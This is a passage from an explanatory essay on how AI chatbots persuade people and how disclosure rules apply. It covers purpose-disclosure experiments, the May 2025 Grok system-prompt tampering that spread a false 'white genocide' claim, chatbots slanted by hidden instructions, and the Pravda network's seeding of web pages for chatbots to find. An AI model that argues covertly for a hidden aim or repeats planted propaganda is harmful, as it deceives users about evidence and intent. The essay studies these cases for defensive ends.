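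The best evidence on chatbots that pass as human is still the two experiments on conspiracy beliefs described earlier, and their results conflict. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for a pro-immigration policy, identifying itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI. This design could test whether the claimed identity mattered, but their comparison of the chatbot with a video of a human advocate cannot, because they merged the two groups for it.

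### Persuasion knowledge

The usual explanation for why purpose disclosure works comes from advertising research. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, in which people gradually learn how others try to influence them and use this knowledge when they recognise an attempt. A shopper may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment, but once he realises it is a sales technique, he understands it differently and can decide how to respond.

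This recognition depends on knowing the speaker's purpose, which an AI label doesn't state. People use chatbots for recipes, homework and medical questions, so they have little reason to expect a sales pitch just because the speaker is an AI. The theory also implies that disclosure should have little effect when the purpose is already obvious, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research on sponsored Facebook posts in support. Readers learn almost nothing from a notice that a shoe company's own post is an advertisement, but they could learn a lot from the same notice on a friend's recommendation.

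The results fit the theory fairly well. On a scale of 1 to 7, people who knew the chatbot's aim scored 0.71 points higher on awareness of the persuasion attempt than people who saw only the AI label. The label alone did not raise awareness. People who knew the aim also reported 0.49 points more counterarguing, which means looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments or thinking of contrary evidence. They rated the chatbot 0.62 points more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards it on a 100-point scale.

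They were not noticeably angrier, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. Psychologists have long argued that people resist persuasion partly because they resent the threat to their freedom to decide, a reaction called reactance. If reactance had been the main reason for the resistance here, anger should have risen. People seem mostly to have examined the arguments more critically.

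But participants answered the questions about counterarguing after they rated the policy, so some may have decided not to change their minds and then described themselves as having argued back. The chat transcripts are better evidence because they date from before the final ratings. About twice as many people openly disagreed with the chatbot when they knew its aim, although most people in every group never did.

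People in the other groups also had some awareness of the chatbot's aim. Without any disclosure, average awareness of the persuasion attempt was about 4.6, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. A chatbot that keeps arguing for one policy is easy to suspect. The card may have worked partly by confirming such suspicions and partly by reminding people of them while they read.

### Why true facts deserve less weight from an advocate

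Using the same method as Hackenburg and colleagues, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims in this experiment were accurate, even though it made almost three times as many claims per message as the earlier chatbots had on average. Newer models may be able to supply more facts without making more mistakes, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and a different mix of instructions.

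The chatbot's aim is relevant to whether the participants were right to resist, even if its facts were true, because someone had instructed it to choose facts that supported one side.

Suppose there are ten good facts in favour of a policy and ten against it. If an impartial adviser picked seven of the twenty at random, the chance that all seven favoured the policy would be about 1 in 650. A user who thinks the chatbot is such an adviser, and hears seven facts in favour and none against, would reasonably conclude that the evidence strongly supports the policy. But an advocate would give him seven favourable facts every time. Once he knows that the chatbot is arguing for the policy, he can still accept each fact, but he can no longer infer anything about the rest of the evidence from their one-sidedness.

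The median number of claims in a conversation was also seven. This example may explain why about half of the effect survived the disclosure. People who learn something new and relevant have a reason to change their minds somewhat, no matter who chose it. The remaining 6.3 points could therefore partly reflect a sensible response to evidence rather than a failure of the disclosure. The experiment cannot separate the two, and nobody knows whether people who read the card discounted the facts by the right amount.

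The study also leaves open whether the disclosure helps people tell good information from bad. There were so few false claims that the researchers could hardly test whether people rejected them more often than true ones. If the card makes people more sceptical of everything, it resembles the AI labels on headlines that lowered belief in both true and false stories.

As its title indicates, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that language models are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased. Knowing about a bias, like reading the instructions on the card, gives people a reason to expect a one-sided selection.

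### What the longer card left uncertain

The longer card revealed the aim, the position, the method and the order to keep the aim secret, and only their combined effect was measured. The order makes the result hardest to interpret, because it gave people evidence of dishonesty as well as of a purpose. An honest campaign's card would have no such order to reveal and might reduce persuasion less. However, the feeling of having been deceived rose only slightly, from 1.74 to 2.02 out of 7, which suggests that the secrecy was not the main reason for the effect. A further group that saw the aim without the order would have settled this.

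The share of persuasion that the card removed is also less certain than the difference between the groups. Everyone talked to the persuasive chatbot, so there was no control group to show how much ratings would have risen without it. If 2 points of the rise in every group came from something else, such as a wish to please the researchers, the card cut the chatbot's true effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, a reduction of 59% instead of 50%. But people who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may not like to admit that it succeeded, so the card may have reduced the persuasion they reported more than the persuasion that occurred.

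Only 79% of the group that saw the longer card correctly remembered that it disclosed the chatbot's aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that among people who remembered, the disclosure reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points, or nearly two-thirds of the persuasive effect seen with only an AI label. This analysis was exploratory, and it assumes that the card had no effect on people who forgot the disclosure.

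In the statistical model, the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 issues. This is limited evidence that the effect was consistent across issues, because the model pulls the estimate for each issue towards the overall average, and each group had only about eight people per issue. The similar reduction in the more persuadable and less persuadable halves of the list is better evidence.

People who see such a card before every conversation may stop reading it, as many do with cookie notices. The experiment lasted only a few minutes, so it could not test this, and without a follow-up it could not show whether the card's effect lasts. Older research on the sleeper effect gives some reason to hope it does, because early warnings kept their effect better than late ones, but those warnings were usually about a bad source rather than a stated aim.

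### Aims that a card might not reveal

A purpose disclosure relies on the operator to describe the purpose accurately. An operator could write "This chatbot provides information about energy policy" on the card of a chatbot that argues against wind farms. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want purpose disclosures to be binding and open to audits. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, David Rand, who worked on both large chatbot studies, has suggested that campaign finance law should require more openness about AI, including canvassing bots.

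Even publishing a chatbot's exact instructions would not always tell users what it is trying to do. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a method in which a separate model predicted which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the user's opinion most, and the system sent that one. They also trained models on thousands of successful persuasive conversations, although this did not make the models significantly more persuasive. An operator could use similar methods to build a persuasive aim into a system, then publish its real instructions, which only ask it to be helpful. An auditor would have to examine the training and the selection of replies as well as the instructions. Vargiu and Nai call for openness about what developers train their systems to do, as well as for telling users that they are talking to an AI.

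The experiment also could not show whether the card would stop people from starting to talk to the chatbot, because participants had to complete two rounds to continue with the survey. After those rounds, people who knew the aim stayed slightly longer than those who saw no disclosure, perhaps because they wanted to argue. In a real campaign, many people might read "instructed to change your opinion" and close the window, which would reduce the campaign's influence much more than the 6.8 points suggest.

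Many people would never have started a political conversation with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues regard people's willingness to have long political conversations with AI as perhaps the most important limit on its influence outside a survey. The title of a recent field experiment gives its result: *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). The 12.6 points came from paid participants, instructions that made the chatbot persuasive, and policies on which opinions move easily, so disclosure may remove much less persuasion in everyday use.

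### The cost to honest public campaigns

Some persuasion is in the public interest. A health authority might use a chatbot that encourages parents to vaccinate their children against measles and accurately answers each parent's worries. If the chatbot disclosed its aim as fully as the longer card did, it could lose about half of its effect on the people who talked to it, and parents who would have changed their minds for good reasons might not.

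Disclosing the aim could also harm the authority's reputation. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, people who knew the aim rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable, by 0.34 points on a 7-point scale, and were more in favour of penalties such as publicly holding it to account, by 0.35 points. The AI label alone had neither effect, so campaigns can disclose that they use AI with much less damage to their reputation than if they disclose what they use it for.

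The drop in acceptability was modest, however. People who knew the aim still rated the campaign's acceptability at about 4.5, above the midpoint of 4, so on balance they did not object to it. They may also have disapproved partly because the chatbot was ordered to hide the aim. A health authority could remove that order and have the chatbot begin by explaining that it will make the case for vaccination. The parents would then learn the aim from the authority itself, which might seem more honest than a warning on a card.

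A competing campaign against vaccination would gain an advantage by disclosing nothing. In an invented example, the health authority's chatbot and the opponents' chatbot each move people by 12 points in opposite directions, so their effects cancel out among people who talk to both. If only the health authority discloses its aim and its effect falls to 6 points, those people end up 6 points closer to the opponents' view. A disclosure rule that only honest campaigns follow can therefore do harm even when the disclosure works as intended. The opponents would risk a backlash if someone exposed them later, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test how people react when they learn a chatbot's aim after the conversation.

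## Chatbots trusted because they are AI

Unlike a black propagandist, the operator of an openly labelled chatbot may gain nothing from hiding that the speaker is an AI. Lin and Zhang's experiment in China suggested that an AI label can even make false posts more credible, perhaps because people see machines as objective.

Some people already use openly labelled chatbots to check facts. On X, users tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in replies to ask whether a post is true. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary research that found growing demand for such checks across party lines. These users know that Grok is an AI, but they may be wrong about whether it is neutral.

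### Whether people see AI as neutral

Many people expect machines to be fair. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) collects studies on this, including one by Vicente and colleagues in which people who used AI for medical decisions saw it as "objective, secure and impartial", even when it reproduced biases from its training data. Li found that people think self-interest and bad intentions influence algorithms less than they influence humans. Chatbots probably encourage this impression by using an encyclopedic tone, referring to "studies" and presenting answers as summaries of existing views.

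A language model has no salary to protect, so it makes sense not to suspect it of ordinary self-interest. But the company that writes its instructions has interests, and so do many of the people who write the web pages it reads.

In direct comparisons, though, an AI label is rarely more persuasive than a human one. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs described earlier, Boissin and colleagues found no advantage for the AI label, and Ballot and colleagues found a disadvantage. In the second experiment, participants who believed more strongly in the objectivity of machines changed their minds more, but this is only a correlation.

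Two other experiments also found a bias against AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people judged the reasoning in online comments and trusted those labelled as human more than those labelled as AI. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people whether they agreed with a justification for a choice, and to guess whether a person or a language model had written it. Participants had no overall preference for the human answers, and in especially difficult moral dilemmas they preferred the model's. Yet they were systematically biased against AI, and evidently agreed less with an answer when they thought an AI had written it.

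Whether people trust AI probably depends on its role. They may trust a machine to look something up but not to campaign. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that people expect political persuasion to be authentic and accountable, and that handing it to a machine violates this expectation. People may not apply this expectation to a chatbot that answers questions, because it does not look like a campaigner.

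So the evidence does not support a general advantage for AI as a source. But an operator who wants to slant a popular chatbot doesn't need one, because its users come to it with questions and have no particular reason to expect an agenda.

### The Grok incident of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok started telling X users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, this false information appeared for several hours in answers to unrelated questions.

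xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" of the system prompt, which is the set of instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. IT-Online quotes the company's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. xAI did not publish the altered text or name the person who wrote it. Grok itself told users that its instructions were to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", but as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out, a language model is not a reliable witness to its own instructions.

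xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to have a team watch around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got around the existing review process. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

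Everyone who read these answers could see that an AI had written them and could easily find out that xAI operated it, but neither disclosure revealed the instruction. Users found out because the instruction worked so badly that Grok brought up the theme in answers to unrelated questions. If Grok had brought it up only when people asked about South Africa, many of them would probably have taken its answer for a summary of the evidence.

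### Chatbots with a hidden slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested biases that were harder to notice. They told 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, that they would use AI language models, but not that the models might be biased. Hidden instructions made GPT-3.5 liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a control group used a neutral version.

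In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most began by asking the chatbot what the topic was. Democrats who talked to the conservative version became more favourable to conservative ideas than Democrats who talked to the neutral one, and the liberal version made Republicans less favourable to those ideas. The liberal version did not raise support for liberal ideas more than the neutral version did, apparently because the neutral version also moved members of both parties towards them.

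In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four departments. They submitted a draft budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table gives the average change in each department's share, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot leaned away from their own party.

| Department | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
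|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the slant, though only four differed significantly from the control group's. The slanted chatbots did not use noticeably different persuasion techniques from the neutral one, but they emphasised different things. The conservative version talked about "the safety of our citizens" and the liberal version about "a more equitable society", and neither said much that a fact-checker would correct.

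Afterwards, 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot said it was biased. The opinions of those who noticed the bias had moved about as much as everyone else's. This is only weak evidence that noticing a slant gives no protection, because the groups were small and the people who noticed may have received the most heavily slanted replies.

Fisher and colleagues also recommend teaching people about AI, because participants who said they knew more about it than most people seemed to be influenced less. The evidence for this is thin, with one clearly significant result and two marginal ones across a dozen combinations of party and task. People who rate their own knowledge highly may also differ from others in many ways.

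A better test is to assign the warning at random. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* did this with 2,144 people who each discussed one of their misconceptions with a chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. This is a smaller reduction than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found when they revealed a chatbot's actual aim, which cut the effect by about half. Still, it suggests that knowing about a specific slant protects people better than knowing about AI in general.

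As in the vaccination campaign example, the warning had a downside, because this chatbot was trying to correct people's mistakes. A politician could use the same accusation against a chatbot that was right. The warning also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots in general, by 0.10 standard deviations.

Political agreement may matter less when a chatbot is checking facts. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* reports an experiment in which 705 people used chatbots that leaned towards or away from their politics. In both cases, the chatbots' fact-checks, even wrong ones, changed how much people trusted headlines.

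### The Pravda network

Somebody inside xAI slanted Grok by changing its instructions. Outsiders can try to slant a chatbot by publishing material for it to find.

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the French agency Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

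Hardly anyone reads them. One of its English-language sites had an average of 955 visitors a month, and its Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the material was probably meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, who ran DC Weekly, told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI".

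An article can get into a chatbot's answers within hours through web search, often with a link that researchers can count. It can also get in through the data that developers use to train the model, but this takes much longer and leaves no link.

This fits the legitimating source model, with the chatbot in place of the friendly newspaper. Someone who would never visit trump.news-pravda.com may accept the same claim from ChatGPT. An AI label and the name of the company that runs the chatbot would both be accurate, but the user needs to know who is behind the article. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not disclose the network's links to Russia, although some of the sources they listed proved those links. It also found the network cited on Wikipedia, which developers often use as training data, so a claim may pass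 through two trusted sources before reaching the user.

### Two audits with very different results

In its 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as an innocent user who wants to know the facts, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as a "malign actor" who wants the chatbot to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither.

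Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots in April 2025, a month after NewsGuard published its figures. They asked each chatbot 13 questions several times from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim. About 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually while questioning the claim, and only four used a Pravda link to support it.

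Part of the gap comes from the questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to get misinformation, which Alyukov and colleagues criticise as unrealistic. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that some real users do want to produce propaganda. They do, but someone who asks a chatbot for propaganda is not being deceived by it, so those answers are weak evidence about persuasion. These prompts can't explain the whole result, since NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that innocent questions also produced misinformation.

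The scoring probably matters as much. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it urged caution about the claim it repeated, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that supported the claim. Both samples are also smaller than they look. Three of the four chatbots Alyukov and colleagues tested gave nearly the same answers each time, so 416 answers to 13 questions contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would.

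Alyukov and colleagues also dispute the cause, which they think is data voids, or topics that reliable sources hardly cover. All 34 references to Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions that either closely matched the network's own stories or were taken from NewsGuard's list. None came in response to questions about well-known false claims, which many reliable outlets had debunked. If the network had groomed the models, its influence should have shown up more widely.

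This is good evidence against the idea that 3.6 million articles had shifted chatbots' answers on everything. But a data void doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. An operator who invents an event creates a topic that no reliable outlet covers, at least for a few days, and he can fill the gap with his own articles. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found that a single web page controlled by an attacker can be enough. Still, NewsGuard's figures do not show that the Pravda network caused the errors. Only 56 of the 450 chatbot answers linked to one of the network's false stories, and the same claims were available elsewhere.

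### Where chatbots stood in 2026

Three newer tests help settle the dispute. In July, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six popular chatbots for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR also checked the first page of results from ordinary search engines, which challenged the falsehoods less often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than either.

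*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test by Demos, a British think tank. Demos questioned five models about 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner Group. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT.

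GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only data voids. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the Russian defence ministry's claim but added that it could find no independent confirmation. Some of Mistral Large's eight answers were yes, and others were that there was no evidence.

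| Test | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims, some prompts designed to get misinformation | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 questions, broad and narrow | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, 2026 | 50 claims from one fake organisation | 3,000 | 17% served the propaganda, 52% rejected the claim |
| NPR, 2026 | 15 recent falsehoods, two questions each | 180 | About 75% debunked the claim |
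| GDI, 2026 | Data voids only | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim |

How alarming GDI's result looks depends on whether the scoring counts every answer that repeats the claim or only those that present it as true. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and presented it as true in 28% of those, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral presented it as true in about 34% of all its answers.

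Together, the tests favour the data void explanation for answers that rely on web search. Chatbots usually reject false claims that reliable sources have covered, but often repeat false claims that those sources have not covered. How often ordinary users ask about such claims is unknown, and none of these tests measured whether anyone believed the answers.

Training data is a separate problem. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found across six studies that government control of the media already affects what models say. NPR reports that models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. State media could have this effect without targeting chatbots because they publish so much of the Chinese text that models learn from. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models completed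 memorised phrases from state media much more often than the models in the original study.

### Disclosing instructions, sponsors and sources

Publishing a chatbot's instructions would help most against the kind of slant that Fisher and colleagues built, because anyone who read "argue for conservative positions" would know what to expect. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a line from Grok 4's published prompt, "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased", which would also let a reader predict that Grok might dismiss some newspaper reports. According to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, few other large AI companies published their prompts in 2025.

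But an employee who can get around a review can probably also leave the change out of the published copy. Publication would reveal such a change only if the live system automatically posted the instructions it was running. It would not reveal a slant that comes from training or the web.

Disclosing sponsors works when somebody pays the chatbot's operator to promote a product or a cause. It works much less well when the sponsor pays to have web pages written for chatbots to find, because the operator may not know about the payment. Writing such pages is now an ordinary marketing service called generative engine optimisation. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that offer it. Miller and the other Demos researchers warn that a government could use the same methods, though they don't accuse these companies of working for governments.

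For material like the Pravda network's, the most useful disclosure is the origin of the source. The chatbot has to explain who runs the site, because a link to "News-Pravda" or "Foundation to Battle Injustice" means nothing to most readers. In the Demos test, 30.9% of answers discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions. The explanation also has to come early. NPR describes an answer from Meta AI that cast doubt on a false story only in the sixth paragraph.

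Some developers take the seemingly simpler approach of blocking bad sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed the Pravda network from its training data. But the network keeps adding new sites, and its stories come from elsewhere. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites disappeared from nearly all the search results, yet about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason. Trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages for the study, and a blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives because mainstream sites carried those narratives too.

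### Testing for slant from outside

Outside testers can detect a slant in a chatbot without knowing its source. They can ask the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers with those of other models, or with the chatbot's own answers from a week earlier. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) compared how credible different models rated an ethnonationalist statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Grok 4 gave it 24 on average, while Grok 4.1 Fast gave it 75, so a company's good result for one version is weak evidence about the version most people use. The researchers reached the models through the developer interface, so the consumer chatbot's published instructions presumably played no part, and reading them would not have revealed the difference.

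Tests of this kind could have caught the Grok incident quickly. If the altered instructions affected 5% of answers, a tester who asked 100 unrelated questions would have had about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of seeing no sign of them. A slant on a single topic is much harder to find, because the tester has to think to ask about that topic.

Testers also have to decide what counts as neutral, but many political and moral questions have no neutral answer to compare with. Even the control chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment moved people to the left on some topics. Testers can more easily show that a chatbot has changed, or that it differs from its competitors, than that it is fair.

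## What disclosure laws require, and who obeys them

Outsiders can test a chatbot for slant without its operator's help, but they normally rely on the operator to disclose that it is an AI. Several governments therefore require disclosure by law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required AI notices for many AI systems and some of their output. California has banned certain uses of undisclosed bots since 2019. The EU's Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to identify the advertiser, whether or not anyone used AI.

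| | Reveals that the speaker is an AI | Reveals who is behind the message | Reveals that it is meant to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Yes | Only for AI agents, as the European Commission reads it | No |
| California's bot law | Yes | No | No |
| Regulation 2024/900 | No | Yes | Yes, by labelling it a political advertisement |

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 divides its duties between providers, who develop an AI system and release it or use it under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

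Providers of systems that talk to people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the conversation. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must put a machine-readable mark on the output and give people a way to check for it. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. Another duty applies to systems that recognise emotions or sort people by physical characteristics.

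For most chatbots, one prominent notice before the first message is enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or AI companions, and the chatbot must also disclose what it is when asked. Neither a sentence in the terms and conditions nor calling the chatbot an "assistant" counts as disclosure.

Providers can leave the notice out if the AI is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", according to the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The Commission wants providers to use this exception only when there is "almost no doubt left", and not for chatbots that are also open to children and other vulnerable people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's persuasive chatbot would therefore probably still need a label if a campaign offered it to the public, even though 98% of their participants recognised it as AI without one.

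The guidelines go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, handling correspondence or negotiating contracts. According to the European Commission, an agent must disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, which is operator disclosure. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with the EU's planned digital identity wallets, which would add authentication. But Article 50 itself mentions only telling people that they are interacting with an AI, so a court might not accept the Commission's reading. It is unclear whether a chatbot that only argues for a policy would count as an agent. The guidelines don't require an agent to disclose that it is meant to change someone's opinion.

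### Persuasion that needs no label

A deployer can publish AI-written text on public affairs without a label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer has to check the facts, not just the spelling. The exception lapses if an AI substantially changes the text afterwards. The publisher should also make the contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

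DC Weekly could hardly have qualified for the exception, since its operators published articles that still contained the instructions given to the model. An honest publisher that uses the exception replaces the AI label with information about who is responsible for the text, which is closer to what DC Weekly's readers needed. That information may still be limited, because the Commission accepts the contact details of a "function", such as an editor, instead of a person's name.

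The duty on chatbots covers only direct interaction with people. The Commission gives AI bots on social networks as an example of this, so a system that automatically argues with forum users would normally have to identify itself. If an employee reviews the model's replies and posts them himself, this duty does not apply. His employer might still have to label them as text on a matter of public interest, unless the review was thorough enough for the editorial exception.

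The Zurich researchers might have been exempt altogether, because the Act excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, researchers testing whether people can distinguish a talking AI from a human don't have to tell participants which it is. Ethics rules and data protection law still apply to such experiments.

The Act also exempts individuals who deploy AI in a purely personal capacity. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, understood the draft guidelines to mean that such deepfakes might need a label if they concerned matters of public interest. Under the final guidelines, a party supporter who fakes a video of an opposing candidate on his own initiative apparently has no duty to label it. If he makes it on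 behalf of the campaign, the campaign must label it, though viewers would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

Platforms that only host AI content are not deployers under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission encourages them to preserve other people's labels but cannot use Article 50 of the Act to require it. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create, and one way to do this is to label deceptive images, audio and video prominently. That law covers fakes whether or not they were made with AI.

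### Deadlines, marks and fines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed one of these duties in the summer of 2026. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. The deadline for chatbot notices and visible labels did not change. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before August, but old AI-written text needs a label if someone publishes it now.

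A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives companies a standard way to comply with the rules on marking and labelling, but it does not cover the chatbot notice. The code adds no duties to those in the Act, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since approved the code, so companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply.

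Marks have to be effective, reliable, robust against tampering and readable across different companies' systems. Garina explains that no single technique achieves all four, so the code asks providers to combine several. For example, they can attach information to a file and also hide a watermark in the picture or sound itself. The law firm PLMJ notes that one kind of mark is enough for free-form text, because plain text cannot carry attached information. This gives the least protection to text, the kind of content that matters most here, since the Reddit comments, news articles and chatbot conversations described in earlier sections were all text.

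By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission. The 103 signatories of the section for providers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and DeepSeek were not listed, but they still have to obey the law. The 219 signatories of the section for deployers included Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, several Greek news sites and the offices of the advertising agency McCann in seven Balkan cities. All of them can be located and have reputations to protect, so they are much easier to regulate than an anonymous propagandist.

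Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The 2026 amendment also gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers over systems whose provider built the underlying model. The office can inspect premises, demand information and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate, powers that suit large AI developers with physical premises.

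### California's bot law

California's legislature passed its bot law in 2018, before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. The law forbids people to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. It applies only if they do this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. Users are not liable if they clearly and conspicuously state that the account is a bot.

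These conditions exclude a lot of persuasion. If a bot posing as a voter makes only accurate claims about a ballot measure, a prosecutor would struggle to show that its operator meant to deceive anyone about the content. The law also defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An operator who approves each reply, as the Zurich researchers did, could dispute that the accounts are bots.

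None of the main real cases in earlier sections would clearly have broken the law, even if it had applied where they happened. Steve Kramer used a telephone recording, not an online account. DC Weekly spread stories about Ukraine through articles and videos that were not part of any sale and mostly not aimed at a particular election. The Zurich accounts argued about topics ranging from teachers' pay to Black Lives Matter. The invented hospital chain in the first section fits best, because it was trying to influence a ballot measure and "Anna" was not a nurse, but a prosecutor would still need evidence of what the chain intended.

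The law puts no duty on platforms and sets no penalty of its own, so prosecutors have to rely on the state's general consumer protection powers. There appears to be almost no public record of its enforcement. A 2025 bill, AB 410, proposed dropping the requirement to prove deceptive intent and making bots identify themselves in their first message. Two federal AI labelling bills from 2023 did not pass, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025).

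Some newer state laws instead require disclosure on request or at regular intervals. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers generally has to say so when a customer clearly asks. New York makes companies that offer AI companions remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's own companion law, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders for children and lets people who are harmed sue the company. Lawmakers wrote the companion rules mainly to protect lonely or suicidal users, but the reminders could also matter for persuasion, since users may forget a notice they saw at the start.

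### Naming the sponsor

Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since October 2025. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise it, political advertisements must be labelled as such and name their sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to choose who sees the advertisement, recipients must also be told the main criteria and logic behind the selection. A voter could find out, for example, that she was shown a message about pensions because of her age.

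The rules cover messages from political parties and candidates, and paid messages from anyone else that are designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation. They do not cover opinions people express in a personal capacity. If the hospital chain had paid for its forty-one comments in an EU country, the regulation would probably have required each comment to name the chain.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider the regulation a better model for persuasive AI than Article 50, though it does not govern chatbots as such. Even a version written for chatbots would disclose less than the card that halved persuasion in their experiment, because the sponsor would not have to publish the chatbot's instructions. People who see something labelled a political advertisement do at least learn that somebody wants their support.

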